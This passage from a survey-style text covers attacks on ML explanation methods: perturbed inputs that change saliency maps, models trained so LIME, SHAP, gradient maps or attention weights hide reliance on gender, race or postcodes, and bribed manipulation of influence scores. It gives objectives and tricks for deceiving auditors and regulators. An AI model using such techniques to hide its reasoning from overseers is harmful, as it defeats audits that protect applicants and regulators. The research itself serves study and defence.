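An explanation describes a particular input, so it may be right for it to change when the input does. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that this applies to their own attack. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one image, both before and after the perturbation. In their view, the fragility comes from the network, and the attack does not show that the explanation method is broken.

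Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Rethinking Robustness*, arguing that the usual tests mix up the robustness of an explanation method with that of the network, because two images can look alike to a person and still produce quite different outputs. They propose comparing explanations only for images that are close together and have similar scores for the predicted class. They trained a separate image generator for each original to produce such images, then measured the average change in the explanation.

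They tested the new measure on pairs of well-trained and poorly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where the networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent, an older measure ranked integrated gradients as the least robust method for the better network but the fourth most robust for the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. This consistency is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show that the order is right.

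The objection applies less to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept the output almost constant. Their altered images would probably count as similar under the new definition too. The new measure is also an average, so it may give little weight to a rare image that an attacker has searched for. It is better suited to measuring how stable explanations are in ordinary use than how safe they are from manipulation.

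Chen and colleagues replied to the general worry by arguing that nobody can trust a model with brittle attributions, although they acknowledged that a robust attribution may still be wrong. The pathologist's example supports their argument. She wants to know which tissue to examine, and a map that is correct for one image is little help if an indistinguishable image with the same output has a completely different map. Whether the method or the network is at fault matters less to her than to the person who has to repair the system.

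Robustness alone is not enough, since a method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly robust but useless. Kiourti and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between robustness and fidelity, which is how well a method's scores correspond to the change in output from removing features. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method in their tests but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients were less robust but more faithful.

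### Defences and recent work

Another defence is to train the network so that its explanations are harder to manipulate. During training, Chen and colleagues searched for slightly altered images that changed the integrated gradients a lot, and penalized the network for those changes. They compared this with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which protects predictions by training on images altered to cause mistakes. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked pixels that were still top-ranked after an attack, using the top 1,000 for Flower and the top 100 for the other data sets. GTSRB contains pictures of traffic signs.

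| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Attribution training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 72.1 |
| GTSRB | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.0 |
| Flower | 8.1 | 55.9 | 66.3 |

Most of the gain on Flower came from adversarial training alone, so making predictions robust also protects explanations to some extent. Attribution training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Chen and colleagues also found attribution training hard to optimize, especially in deep networks. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* reports a slightly higher overlap on Flower, 68.0 per cent.

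These figures measure resistance to a particular attack, and a better search might find a perturbation that the attack missed. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) notes that such training does not guarantee protection against every permitted perturbation, and instead offers an upper bound on how much the explanation can change. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) makes the same criticism of earlier defences and aims to guarantee robustness by smoothing the explanations. For text, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in wording.

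Research on new attacks has continued. *eXIAA* (2025), for example, uses DeepLIFT SHAP among other explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats the original attacks as an established result, but it overstates them by claiming that the change in the explanation can be arbitrarily large. A fixed ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, and therefore of possible gradients, so the change in a gradient explanation is bounded.

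Some recent guarantees address a different attack, in which the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) considers a classifier that combines predictions from many small groups of features. An attacker who alters a few features can affect only the groups that contain them, and must change enough of those groups' predictions to change the result. The altered features therefore tend to receive high scores, and *EnsembleSHAP* proves that its method detects them. This would help an investigator find the words or pixels behind a wrong prediction, but it doesn't protect the pathologist, because the prediction in that case was correct.

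## Manipulating feature attributions by altering the model

The owner of a model can train it to give misleading explanations for every input, including new ones, whereas someone who alters inputs has to attack each image separately. Training the model this way leaves the inputs unchanged, so it also works on loan applications.

If our bank trains a second model to hide its reliance on postcodes, that model will pass a regulator's test of its accuracy on past applications. The regulator can't compare its explanations with the original model's, because the bank never shows her the original.

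*Fairwashing* (2019) described the risk that a company could use explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Its algorithm, LaundryML, searches for simple lists of rules that match an unfair model's decisions while meeting a fairness criterion. The company could then present one of these lists as the explanation. A company can still mislead a regulator who requires a standard method, such as LIME or SHAP, by building the model so that the method gives a misleading explanation even when run correctly.

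### Recognizing the explainer's queries

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by querying the model on altered copies of the input, and many of these copies describe people who could hardly exist. If our applicant is 22 and SHAP replaces some of her other entries with those of a typical older customer, it may query the model about a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used these unnatural queries to hide a biased model, f, behind a harmless one, ψ. The owner submits a combined model, e:

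e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

To choose between the biased model and the harmless one, they trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to tell real records from copies altered the way LIME or SHAP would alter them. A real applicant gets the biased model's decision. When LIME explains that decision, most of its queries go to the harmless model, so its explanation describes the harmless model. For one person in their data, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the coefficient of an irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42.

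They tested the attack on three data sets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased model used only race in the first two and only gender in the third, while the harmless model used one or two decoy features. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation, and how often the combined model built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as the biased model.

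| Data set | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same prediction as biased model (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 84 | 67 | 91 |
| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 71 | 75 |
| German Credit | 91 | 85 | – | 80 |

The attack on LIME succeeded almost completely, and the combined model always made the same predictions as the biased one on real data. The attack on SHAP was weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. Slack and colleagues write in the introduction that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case, but with two decoys that feature still ranked first in about 30 per cent of cases. They attribute this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which spreads the scores over several features when no single feature decides the outcome.

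The SHAP attack also changed many real predictions, so the model would discriminate less consistently than the attacker intended. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the combined model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of the test cases. If the decoy rule agrees with the biased rule half the time by chance, the detector must have misclassified about half of the real communities as queries.

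The owner also has to know which method the regulator will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing a method's settings made little difference. LIME was still fooled when Slack and colleagues varied the size of the neighbourhood it samples, and SHAP was still fooled when they summarized the background data with 5 or 15 typical records instead of 10. A regulator would therefore gain more by keeping her choice of method secret than by varying its settings, though the bank could try to train its detector on both kinds of queries.

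*SHLIME* (2025) follows a similar idea by combining LIME and SHAP. It repeats the COMPAS experiment and reports that some combinations reveal the bias substantially better. However, if the combination were public, the model's owner could try to fool it too.

### Adding the explanation to the training loss

The detector is much less useful against gradient saliency, which uses the slope of the model at the real input and doesn't query distant ones. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already found another way to attack explanations of this kind. They started with a trained image network and continued training it to minimize

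L(w) = L_C(w) + λL_F(w, w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the original parameters and w the new ones. L_C is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. L_F is an explanation loss, which is small when the explanations look the way the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Later attacks on influence scores used the same kind of objective.

One version of the explanation loss makes the network's explanations highlight the same region of every image, such as the border:

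L_F = (1/n) Σ (1/d)‖h(xᵢ; w) − m‖²

h(xᵢ; w) is the explanation map for image i, d is the number of values in the map, and m is a mask with ones in the chosen region and zeros elsewhere. Other versions lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, or move the map's centre of mass, as Ghorbani and colleagues had done by altering images. The most ambitious version swaps the explanations of two classes. For a picture containing an elephant and a fire engine, the explanation for "elephant" should highlight the fire engine.

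They attacked three networks trained on ImageNet, using Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the layers. The table gives the range over all versions of the attack, counting only cases where they measured success with the explanation method they had trained against.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after manipulation (%) | Success, moving or hiding the highlight (%) | Success, swapping two classes (%) |
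|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 70.4–72.1 | 81.0–99.9 | 1.0–95.0 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 73.0–75.9 | 61.5–99.9 | 31.5–87.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 71.7–73.7 | 26.6–98.3 | 0.0–4.0 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. A regulator who saw only the manipulated network would have no reason to suspect a drop. The success rates depend on thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose themselves, so they are better for comparing the attacks than for judging how many people each would deceive. The swap failed on DenseNet121, so this method can't always give a model's owner the explanation she wants.

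When an image is altered, its changed explanation may still be correct. Heo and colleagues tested whether the changed explanations from one of their manipulated networks were also correct by altering pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the class score fell. When they took the order from the original importance map, the score fell almost equally fast in the original and manipulated networks. It fell more slowly with the order from the manipulated map than with a random order. The manipulated network therefore still relied on roughly the same pixels as before, and its explanation highlighted pixels that mattered less than random ones.

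A manipulation aimed at one method can also affect another. On VGG19, the swap trained against LRP also succeeded against Grad-CAM for 96.5 per cent of test images, whereas the one trained against Grad-CAM hardly affected LRP. Adding random noise to a manipulated network's weights did not expose the manipulation, and training another network to resist altered images did not prevent it. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. When Heo and colleagues got it to produce a convincing false map, the network lost about 10 per cent of its top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the right class is among its five best guesses.

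### Why the data leave the explanations open

Training determines a model's outputs only where there are data, and real data fill very little of the space of possible inputs. Most random arrangements of pixels, for example, are not pictures of anything. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues assume that the data lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A gradient explanation includes the model's slopes both along this surface and away from it. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface must have the same slopes along it, but their slopes away from it can be completely different.

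They illustrate this with a bank that scores applicants on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and on income. The model is a logistic regression with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so gender dominates and the gradient explanation shows it. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, in a country where everyone pays 40 per cent. For every applicant,

0.4 × income − taxes = 0

The bank can therefore add 1,000 times the left-hand side to the score without changing any decision. The weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. For an applicant with an income of 1, gradient × input now gives an attribution of 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes, which makes her gender look irrelevant. Adding the two financial attributions would reveal the manipulation, since they sum to only 0.1, but a reader looking for the largest bars in a chart may not do so.

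For a general classifier g, Anders and colleagues proved that another classifier exists that agrees with g everywhere on the data surface but has nearly any explanation the attacker chooses. Let t(x) be the target explanation and h̃(x) the new classifier's explanation. Let D be the number of input features and d the number of dimensions of the surface. With the scores scaled so that none is larger than 0.5 in size,

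(1/D)‖h̃(x) − t(x)‖² ≤ d/D

If pictures with 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.026 out of a possible 1. The proof covers gradients, gradient × input and a simple form of LRP. It makes the attacker's job look easier than it is, because it shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to train one.

To find such a network in practice, they trained a new network to match both the original network's outputs and a target explanation, much as Heo and colleagues had done. The target was a map in the shape of the number 42. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the manipulated maps closely resembled the target on test images, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

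Their repair is to discard the part of the explanation that the data do not determine. They project the gradient onto the data surface, keeping only the slopes along it:

ĥ(x) = P h(x)

P is the projection matrix at x. In the loan example, the original and manipulated models both have a projected gradient of about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. An attacker who knows about the projection can train a model to manipulate the projected map directly, but when Anders and colleagues tried this, the projected maps changed much less than ordinary ones.

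The surface is hard to find. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat plane to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for that, so they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as expensive and challenging for ImageNet. A regulator would also need her own representative data, since a bank that supplied the data could influence the projection.

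### Hiding words from attention weights

Many language models combine the representations of the words in a text by taking a weighted average, and people often read these attention weights as feature attributions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep the weights low on certain words while still using those words. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

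−λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention on the forbidden words, so the penalty is close to zero when A is close to zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

In one task, models distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender helped to predict the answer. In a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, the penalty reduced the attention on gender words from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for a network trained without gender words. The hidden reliance on gender words was clearer in a task where pronouns determined the label. After training a manipulated recurrent network, Pruthi and colleagues set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero, and it still classified more than 99 per cent of the texts correctly. Information about the pronouns had spread to neighbouring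 words before the network applied its attention weights.

The method did not always preserve accuracy. In a sentiment task, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent, though BERT's barely fell. Pruthi and colleagues also showed explanations of the occupation models to three graduate students, who thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. With so few participants, this mainly shows that the deception can work on someone who has no reason to expect it.

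### Explaining a decision to an opponent

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the bank may not need an attack. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it. In the adversarial case, the bank has an interest in giving an explanation that the customer cannot challenge.

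Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This makes the problem worse, because an examiner has no correct explanation to compare with the bank's. LIME approximates the slope of the model near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a reference population, and both are valid things to measure. The bank can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and defend each choice as reasonable.

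The choice of reference data alone can hide discrimination. The honest model has weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. For its linear score, before conversion to a probability, a common version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. If half of the reference population are women, a woman's gender gets an attribution of 0.9 × (−1 − 0) = −0.9. If the bank compares her only with other women, which it could defend as comparing like with like, the attribution is 0.9 × (−1 + 1) = 0.

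The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a data set of diabetes patients, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest that agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels. These comparisons used small, standard data sets and a few illustrated cases, so they don't establish how often explanations made in good faith would differ at a real bank.

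Counterfactual explanations offer even more choice. They describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income. Bordt and colleagues found that a common model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also warns that a provider can choose among several valid explanations, and states that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general.

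Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the decisions directly. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation is related to it at all. With that access, she can submit realistic applications of her own and test whether the model treats men and women differently, without using the bank's explanations. They concede that such queries may not settle every legal question. They say that where society is unwilling to give the owner any discretion, it should forbid black-box models and require simpler ones that people can read directly, although they knew of no research on how well those resist manipulation by a dishonest owner.

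Direct testing works well for a regulator looking for discrimination between groups. It helps our applicant less, because she wants to know which entries counted against her and can't query the model thousands of times. Bordt and colleagues would reply that she can't rely on the bank's explanation either. That seems right when nobody checks how the bank produced it, but several later papers try to make such checks possible.

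*ExpProof* (2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues with cryptography. The bank commits to one model for all inputs. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran an agreed algorithm correctly but doesn't reveal the model. This would stop the bank from changing the settings for a particular customer or explaining a different model from the one it uses. But it would not, by itself, rule out a model designed to make the algorithm's explanations misleading, such as the combined model of Slack and colleagues, which is a single fixed model on which LIME runs correctly.

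Another approach is to score the explanation against real data. AXE, introduced in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), measures how well the features that an explanation marks as important predict the model's outputs on a data set. If postcodes drive a bank's decisions, the postcodes of real applicants should predict those decisions better than an irrelevant feature does. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and reports that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. This was a favourable test, because the models relied on a single sensitive feature. A bank whose model relied on several correlated features would probably be harder to catch.

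Direct tests of decisions can fail too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) says that designing audits to withstand advanced manipulation remains an open problem. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) proposes attacks that slightly reshuffle a model's scores after prediction, in a way meant to resemble natural variation. The attacks moved standard fairness measures towards desired thresholds and distorted the importance that SHAP gave to protected features. If the bank also applies the reshuffled scores to its customers, the fairness measures accurately describe how it treats them. To deceive the regulator about its decisions, the bank would have to show her one set of scores and use another. A binding commitment to a single model could help prevent this.

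## Why attacks on data attribution came later

By 2020, researchers had published several ways to manipulate feature attributions, but work on manipulating data attributions came much later. In 2024, Yadav and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored whether an adversary could manipulate influence functions, although in their conclusion they wrote more cautiously that past work had mostly focused on feature attributions. That same year, Wang and colleagues wrote that attacks on data attribution had received "little to no exploration". Two reviews of attacks on explanations let us check these claims.

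### Counting the attacks

For *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) started from papers at major machine-learning conferences and journals and followed the citations to other venues. None of the 25 attacks in their table targets data attribution. Eighteen target feature attributions, and five target other explanations, such as lists of rules or counterfactuals. The other two use explanations to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which breaches privacy but doesn't manipulate the explanation.

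Five of the entries involve data poisoning, but their target is not data attribution. The attacks distort explanations that concern features or concepts, and none tries to change the score of a training example. One alters the training data, and the rest mostly alter the data that an explanation method such as SHAP uses for its calculations.

In *SoK*, a 2024 review, Noppel and Wressnegger list attacks from 30 papers, and again none targets data attribution. This adds little evidence, because about half of the papers also appear in Baniecki and Biecek's table. Noppel and Wressnegger also define an explanation as a set of relevance scores for an input's features, which excludes data attribution. They cite Koh and Liang for example-based explanations, but say that all the techniques they list assign relevance to features, which influence functions do not do.

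Both tables also include a paper in which Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions. Baniecki and Biecek's table entry for it lists only three feature attribution methods, but they mention in one sentence of their text that it used a similar strategy against influence functions.

### An attack on influence functions in 2017

Baniecki and Biecek believe that Ghorbani and colleagues proposed the first adversarial attack on explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues' paper first appeared in 2017, as did Koh and Liang's, so attacks on feature attribution began in the same year as data attribution.

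The attack on influence functions slightly alters the test image, without changing the model or the training data, so that different training images rank as the most influential while the predicted class stays the same. This is possible because every influence score depends on the test image's gradient. In logistic regression, part of the score is the similarity x_testᵀH⁻¹x. Moving the test input by δ changes this similarity by δᵀH⁻¹x, which can be large even for a tiny δ if δ points in a direction where the training data vary little.

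Suppose a logistic regression has two inputs. The first is always 1, and the second is 0 for 99 training examples in 100 and otherwise +1 or −1 equally often. The second input says nothing about the label, so the model gives it a weight of zero. Let the curvature of the training loss be 0.1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. For a test input of (1, 0.005), a training example at (1, 1) has a similarity of

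1/0.1 + 0.005/0.001 = 15

and one at (1, −1) has a similarity of 5. If the attacker changes the test input to (1, −0.005), the two similarities swap. The prediction is exactly the same as before, because the model ignores the second input.

An attack like this could mislead a doctor who checks a diagnosis by looking at the most influential training images. It is less useful to a data seller, because the buyer normally chooses the test cases that determine the payments. Yadav and colleagues cite the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues, but only for its attack on feature attributions.

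### Copies and false names

Researchers who studied markets had worried for years about participants who enter under several names. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, cite work on this problem in distributed systems from 2002 and in auctions from 2004. Data markets make this problem worse because a seller can copy data at almost no cost. Data are also non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others. For this point, Burnat and Davidson cite a 2019 paper by Agarwal and colleagues on markets that connect data sellers with buyers who train models.

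If the identical records that the two credit bureaus sell are worth 1 to the bank, the Shapley value gives each bureau ½. If one bureau sets up a subsidiary that submits another copy, there are three identical sellers and each gets ⅓. The bureau and its subsidiary together get ⅔, although the bank has received nothing new.

Splitting data can pay as well as copying them. Burnat and Davidson give an example of two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets ½. If one of them divides its data between two names, and the model needs all three parts, each name gets ⅓ and that provider again collects ⅔. When n providers are all needed in this way and one of them uses k names, its payment grows by a factor of

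nk / (n + k − 1)

If one of two providers registers under nine names, its payment rises by a factor of 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9. A scheme that pays every registered name its exact Shapley value therefore cannot rule out gains from false names.

Under leave-one-out, by contrast, copying would hurt the seller, because each copy makes the other redundant. Burnat and Davidson describe Xu and colleagues' 2021 valuation method, which is based on the volume of data, as robust to copying by construction. Designers of valuation methods had therefore addressed this kind of cheating before 2024, but their work was separate from the research on attacking explanations.

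*Computational Copyright* (2023), by Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma, proposed using data attribution to compensate copyright holders. Wang and colleagues later adopted its rule of paying only for the top-k examples. They report that Deng and Ma also briefly tried a few heuristic attacks in the paper, such as duplicating data.

Duplication is a natural attack on a top-k rule. Two exact copies have the same gradient and therefore the same influence score, so if an example is paid, its copy often will be too. But exact copies are easy to catch, because the developer only has to compare the records.

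More attacks have followed since 2024. Burnat and Davidson cite two papers from 2025, one by Lee and colleagues on providers who split their data among shell companies and one by Zheng and colleagues on clients who exaggerate the value of their data. The timeline compares these attacks with the work on feature attributions.

| Year | Feature attribution | Data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ghorbani and colleagues alter images to change saliency maps | Koh and Liang bring influence functions to machine learning; Ghorbani and colleagues attack them |
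| 2019 | Heo and colleagues and Slack and colleagues alter models; Dombrowski and colleagues alter images | Ghorbani and Zou value data with the Shapley value |
| 2021 | – | Xu and colleagues propose a valuation robust to copying |
| 2023 | Baniecki and Biecek list 18 attacks | Deng and Ma propose copyright payments and try duplication |
| 2024 | Noppel and Wressnegger review 30 papers | Yadav and colleagues alter models; Wang and colleagues alter training data |
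| 2025 | *eXIAA* presents another attack | Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues study dishonest data providers |

Earlier research dealt mainly with feature attributions, but some of it explored attacks on data attribution. Wang and colleagues describe this accurately and credit Deng and Ma. Yadav and colleagues' stronger claim, that nobody had explored such attacks, overlooks the attack from 2017. Their claim would be easier to defend if it covered only attacks that train a misleading model, since neither review lists an attack of that kind aimed at influence scores.

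### Possible reasons for the delay

The best-documented obstacle is the cost of computation. To train a model that has particular influence scores, an attacker needs to know how the scores change with the parameters. Each score contains the inverse Hessian, which itself depends on the parameters:

∂H⁻¹/∂θⱼ = −H⁻¹(∂H/∂θⱼ)H⁻¹

To manipulate influence scores, an attacker needs third derivatives of the loss and products with the inverse Hessian. Training a model to have a misleading gradient saliency map requires only second derivatives and no inverse. Yadav and colleagues found that, without a more efficient method, a single forward and backward pass through the calculation was not feasible on a GPU with 12 GB of memory, even for a linear model with 206,000 parameters. They note that earlier research had concentrated on computing influence scores efficiently and had not done the same for their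 gradients.

This shows that such an attack required a lot of computation, but not that this requirement deterred anyone. It also doesn't explain why attacks requiring less computation were rare. Copying a record takes almost no computation, and an attacker who alters only the test image can leave the Hessian fixed.

Yadav and colleagues also say that people first used influence functions for harmless debugging. An engineer who searches her own data for wrong labels has no reason to falsify the scores. But engineers debug models with feature attributions too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Feature attributions probably attracted attacks sooner because people outside the company that built the model, such as regulators and rejected applicants, were expected to rely on them. Seven of the 25 entries in Baniecki and Biecek's table use data about credit, bail or criminal defendants,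 which supports this explanation.

Some researchers used influence functions early on to attack models. In 2017, Koh and Liang used them to find changes to training images that would cause a classifier to make mistakes. Baniecki and Biecek also describe an influence-based attack by Mehrabi and colleagues that makes a model less fair. These attacks change what the model predicts, and the influence scores only help the attacker choose the changes.

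Payment gives people a clearer reason to cheat. Ghorbani and Zou's work on data valuation and a proposal by Richardson and colleagues to reward data according to its influence both date from 2019, two years after Koh and Liang's paper. This timing fits the idea that attacks came only once people had a motive. But another five years passed before the attacks of 2024, so proposals for payment can't have been enough by themselves. Wang and colleagues say that generative AI and concerns about copyright made such payments more relevant. Deng and Ma, who proposed copyright payments in 2023, also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Wang, which is probably no coincidence.

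Another reason may be that the relevant research took place in separate fields. Half of the 18 attacks on feature attributions in Baniecki and Biecek's table adapt adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that security researchers already used to fool classifiers. Researchers who worried about duplicated data described the problem in terms of sellers and prices, and neither review of attacks on explanations covers their work. The idea that this separation caused a delay is an inference from what the two fields published, but it is consistent with the neglect of the 2017 attack, which would have been easy to extend.

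### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Yadav and colleagues suggest that influence functions are vulnerable because of the Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In machine learning, it means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. They argue that such models can have different influential examples, at least "up to an extent". To conclude that the danger of manipulation carries over from features to training examples, we need four premises:

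1. Many models predict about equally well.
2. These models differ in which training examples are most influential.
3. Whoever picks the model can therefore pick the ranking.
4. Someone profits from a particular ranking.

There is good evidence that many models predict about equally well, such as the close agreement between Bordt and colleagues' linear model and random forest. For logistic regression with a strictly convex training loss, only one model has the lowest loss. Others can match its accuracy because accuracy measures only how often the predicted label is right, not how confident the prediction is.

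The results on feature attributions don't show that these models have different influential examples. The bank in Anders and colleagues' example hid its reliance on gender by adding a term, built from income and taxes, that is zero for every real applicant. The influence scores would have stayed the same, as long as the original model also had a column for taxes. In logistic regression, the parameters affect these scores only through the probabilities the model gives to the training and test examples, and the added term doesn't change those probabilities.

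To change the influence scores, the bank has to change the model's probabilities without changing too many of its predicted labels. Suppose two past borrowers both repaid and are equally similar to a test applicant. If the model gave one a 40 per cent chance of default and the other 10 per cent, the first has four times as much influence. A different model could swap the two probabilities and still predict that both would repay. The first would then have a quarter of the second's influence, ignoring any change in the Hessian. An examiner would see the difference by comparing the two models' probabilities, but not by comparing only their accuracy.

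A deep network gives the bank more freedom, because two networks with the same outputs can have different gradients with respect to their parameters. Evidence for this premise has to come from comparing how similarly accurate models rank examples. Yadav and colleagues provide some of this evidence by training linear classifiers that are close in accuracy to the honest ones but rank chosen examples much higher.

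Whoever picks the model cannot always pick the ranking. A suitable model might not exist, and even if it does, the attacker has to find it. Yadav and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and any k, some data sets contain an example that no choice of parameters can move into the top k. Such an attack also requires a party that both controls the training and has a reason to favour certain examples.

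The premise that someone profits has the least direct evidence. Yadav and colleagues describe a colluding vendor, and Wang and colleagues describe a dishonest seller, but both are hypothetical. Better evidence would be a contract that ties a supplier's pay to attribution scores, or a known case in which someone tampered with the scores for money.

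## Manipulating influence scores by altering the model

Someone can also train a model to change which training examples appear to matter. Yadav and colleagues developed two such attacks on influence scores in 2024. In *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) still use logistic regression and claim that small changes to a model can alter the attributions as desired. The detailed results below come from the 2024 paper.

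Suppose our bank buys records from several credit bureaus and hires a valuation firm to divide the payment among the bureaus. The higher a record's influence score ranks, the more its bureau earns. One bureau bribes the firm to favour its records.

The firm does not change the records or the test set, and it applies the influence formula correctly. But it delivers parameters θ′ instead of the honestly trained parameters θ̂. With θ′, the model predicts the test labels almost as accurately, but the favoured records rank higher by influence score. Anyone who recalculates the scores from θ′ will get the same numbers as the firm.

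### The targeted attack

Let z* be the record that the firm wants to promote, T the test set, and S the set of training examples that currently rank above z*. The attack looks for the θ′ that minimizes

(1/|S|) Σ I(z, T) − I(z*, T)

subject to ‖θ′ − θ̂‖ ≤ C

The sum covers the examples in S, and the attack computes all scores at θ′. Minimizing the expression raises the target's score and lowers the average score of the examples ranked above it. As the target moves up the ranking, S contains fewer examples.

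The radius C limits the straight-line distance between the honest and the malicious parameters. The Pet model, one of the three that Yadav and colleagues attacked, has about 76,000 weights, so a distance of 0.5 spread evenly would change each weight by less than 0.002. Limiting the distance preserves accuracy only indirectly, so they measured accuracy separately after each attack. As expected, a larger radius made the attack succeed more often and reduced accuracy more.

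The objective is not convex, so the search can get stuck at parameters that no small step improves, even if better ones exist. Yadav and colleagues therefore started the search from five random points within the radius. Each search took 100 steps, and they pulled the parameters back whenever a step went outside the radius. To promote several records at once, they minimized the sum of the objectives for the individual records.

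### Avoiding the derivative of an inverse

Each step needs the gradient of an objective that contains the inverse Hessian. Yadav and colleagues removed the inverse from the differentiation in two stages.

They first combined all the scores into a single product. Let c_z be the weight of each training example's score in the objective: −1 for the target, 1/|S| for an example in S, and 0 for the rest. The objective then equals

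Σ c_z I(z, T) = v₁ᵀH⁻¹v₂

Here v₁ is the negative of the summed test gradients, and v₂ is the sum of the training gradients weighted by c_z. With a = H⁻¹v₁ and b = H⁻¹v₂, the product rule gives the derivative with respect to any parameter:

(∂v₁)ᵀb + aᵀ(∂v₂) − aᵀ(∂H)b

In the second stage, they replaced the objective with

v₁ᵀb + aᵀv₂ − aᵀHb

and treated a and b as constants. At the current parameters this expression has the same value and the same gradient as the original. Its only second-derivative term is a product with H, which ordinary software can differentiate without storing the matrix.

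A one-parameter example shows that the substitution works. Take v₁ = θ, v₂ = 3 and H = θ², so the original objective is 3/θ. At θ = 2, its value is 1.5 and its slope is −0.75. The constants are a = 2/4 = 0.5 and b = 3/4 = 0.75, so the replacement is 0.75θ + 1.5 − 0.375θ². At θ = 2, its value is also 1.5 and its slope is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75. The two expressions differ at θ = 3, so the attack has to recalculate a and b after every step.

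Those calculations still involve products with the inverse Hessian, which Yadav and colleagues estimated with LiSSA, but they need less memory. A forward and backward pass for the model with 206,000 parameters now fitted into 7 GB. For a model with 5,000 parameters, the requirement fell from 8 GB to 1.7 GB.

### Success rates on three image collections

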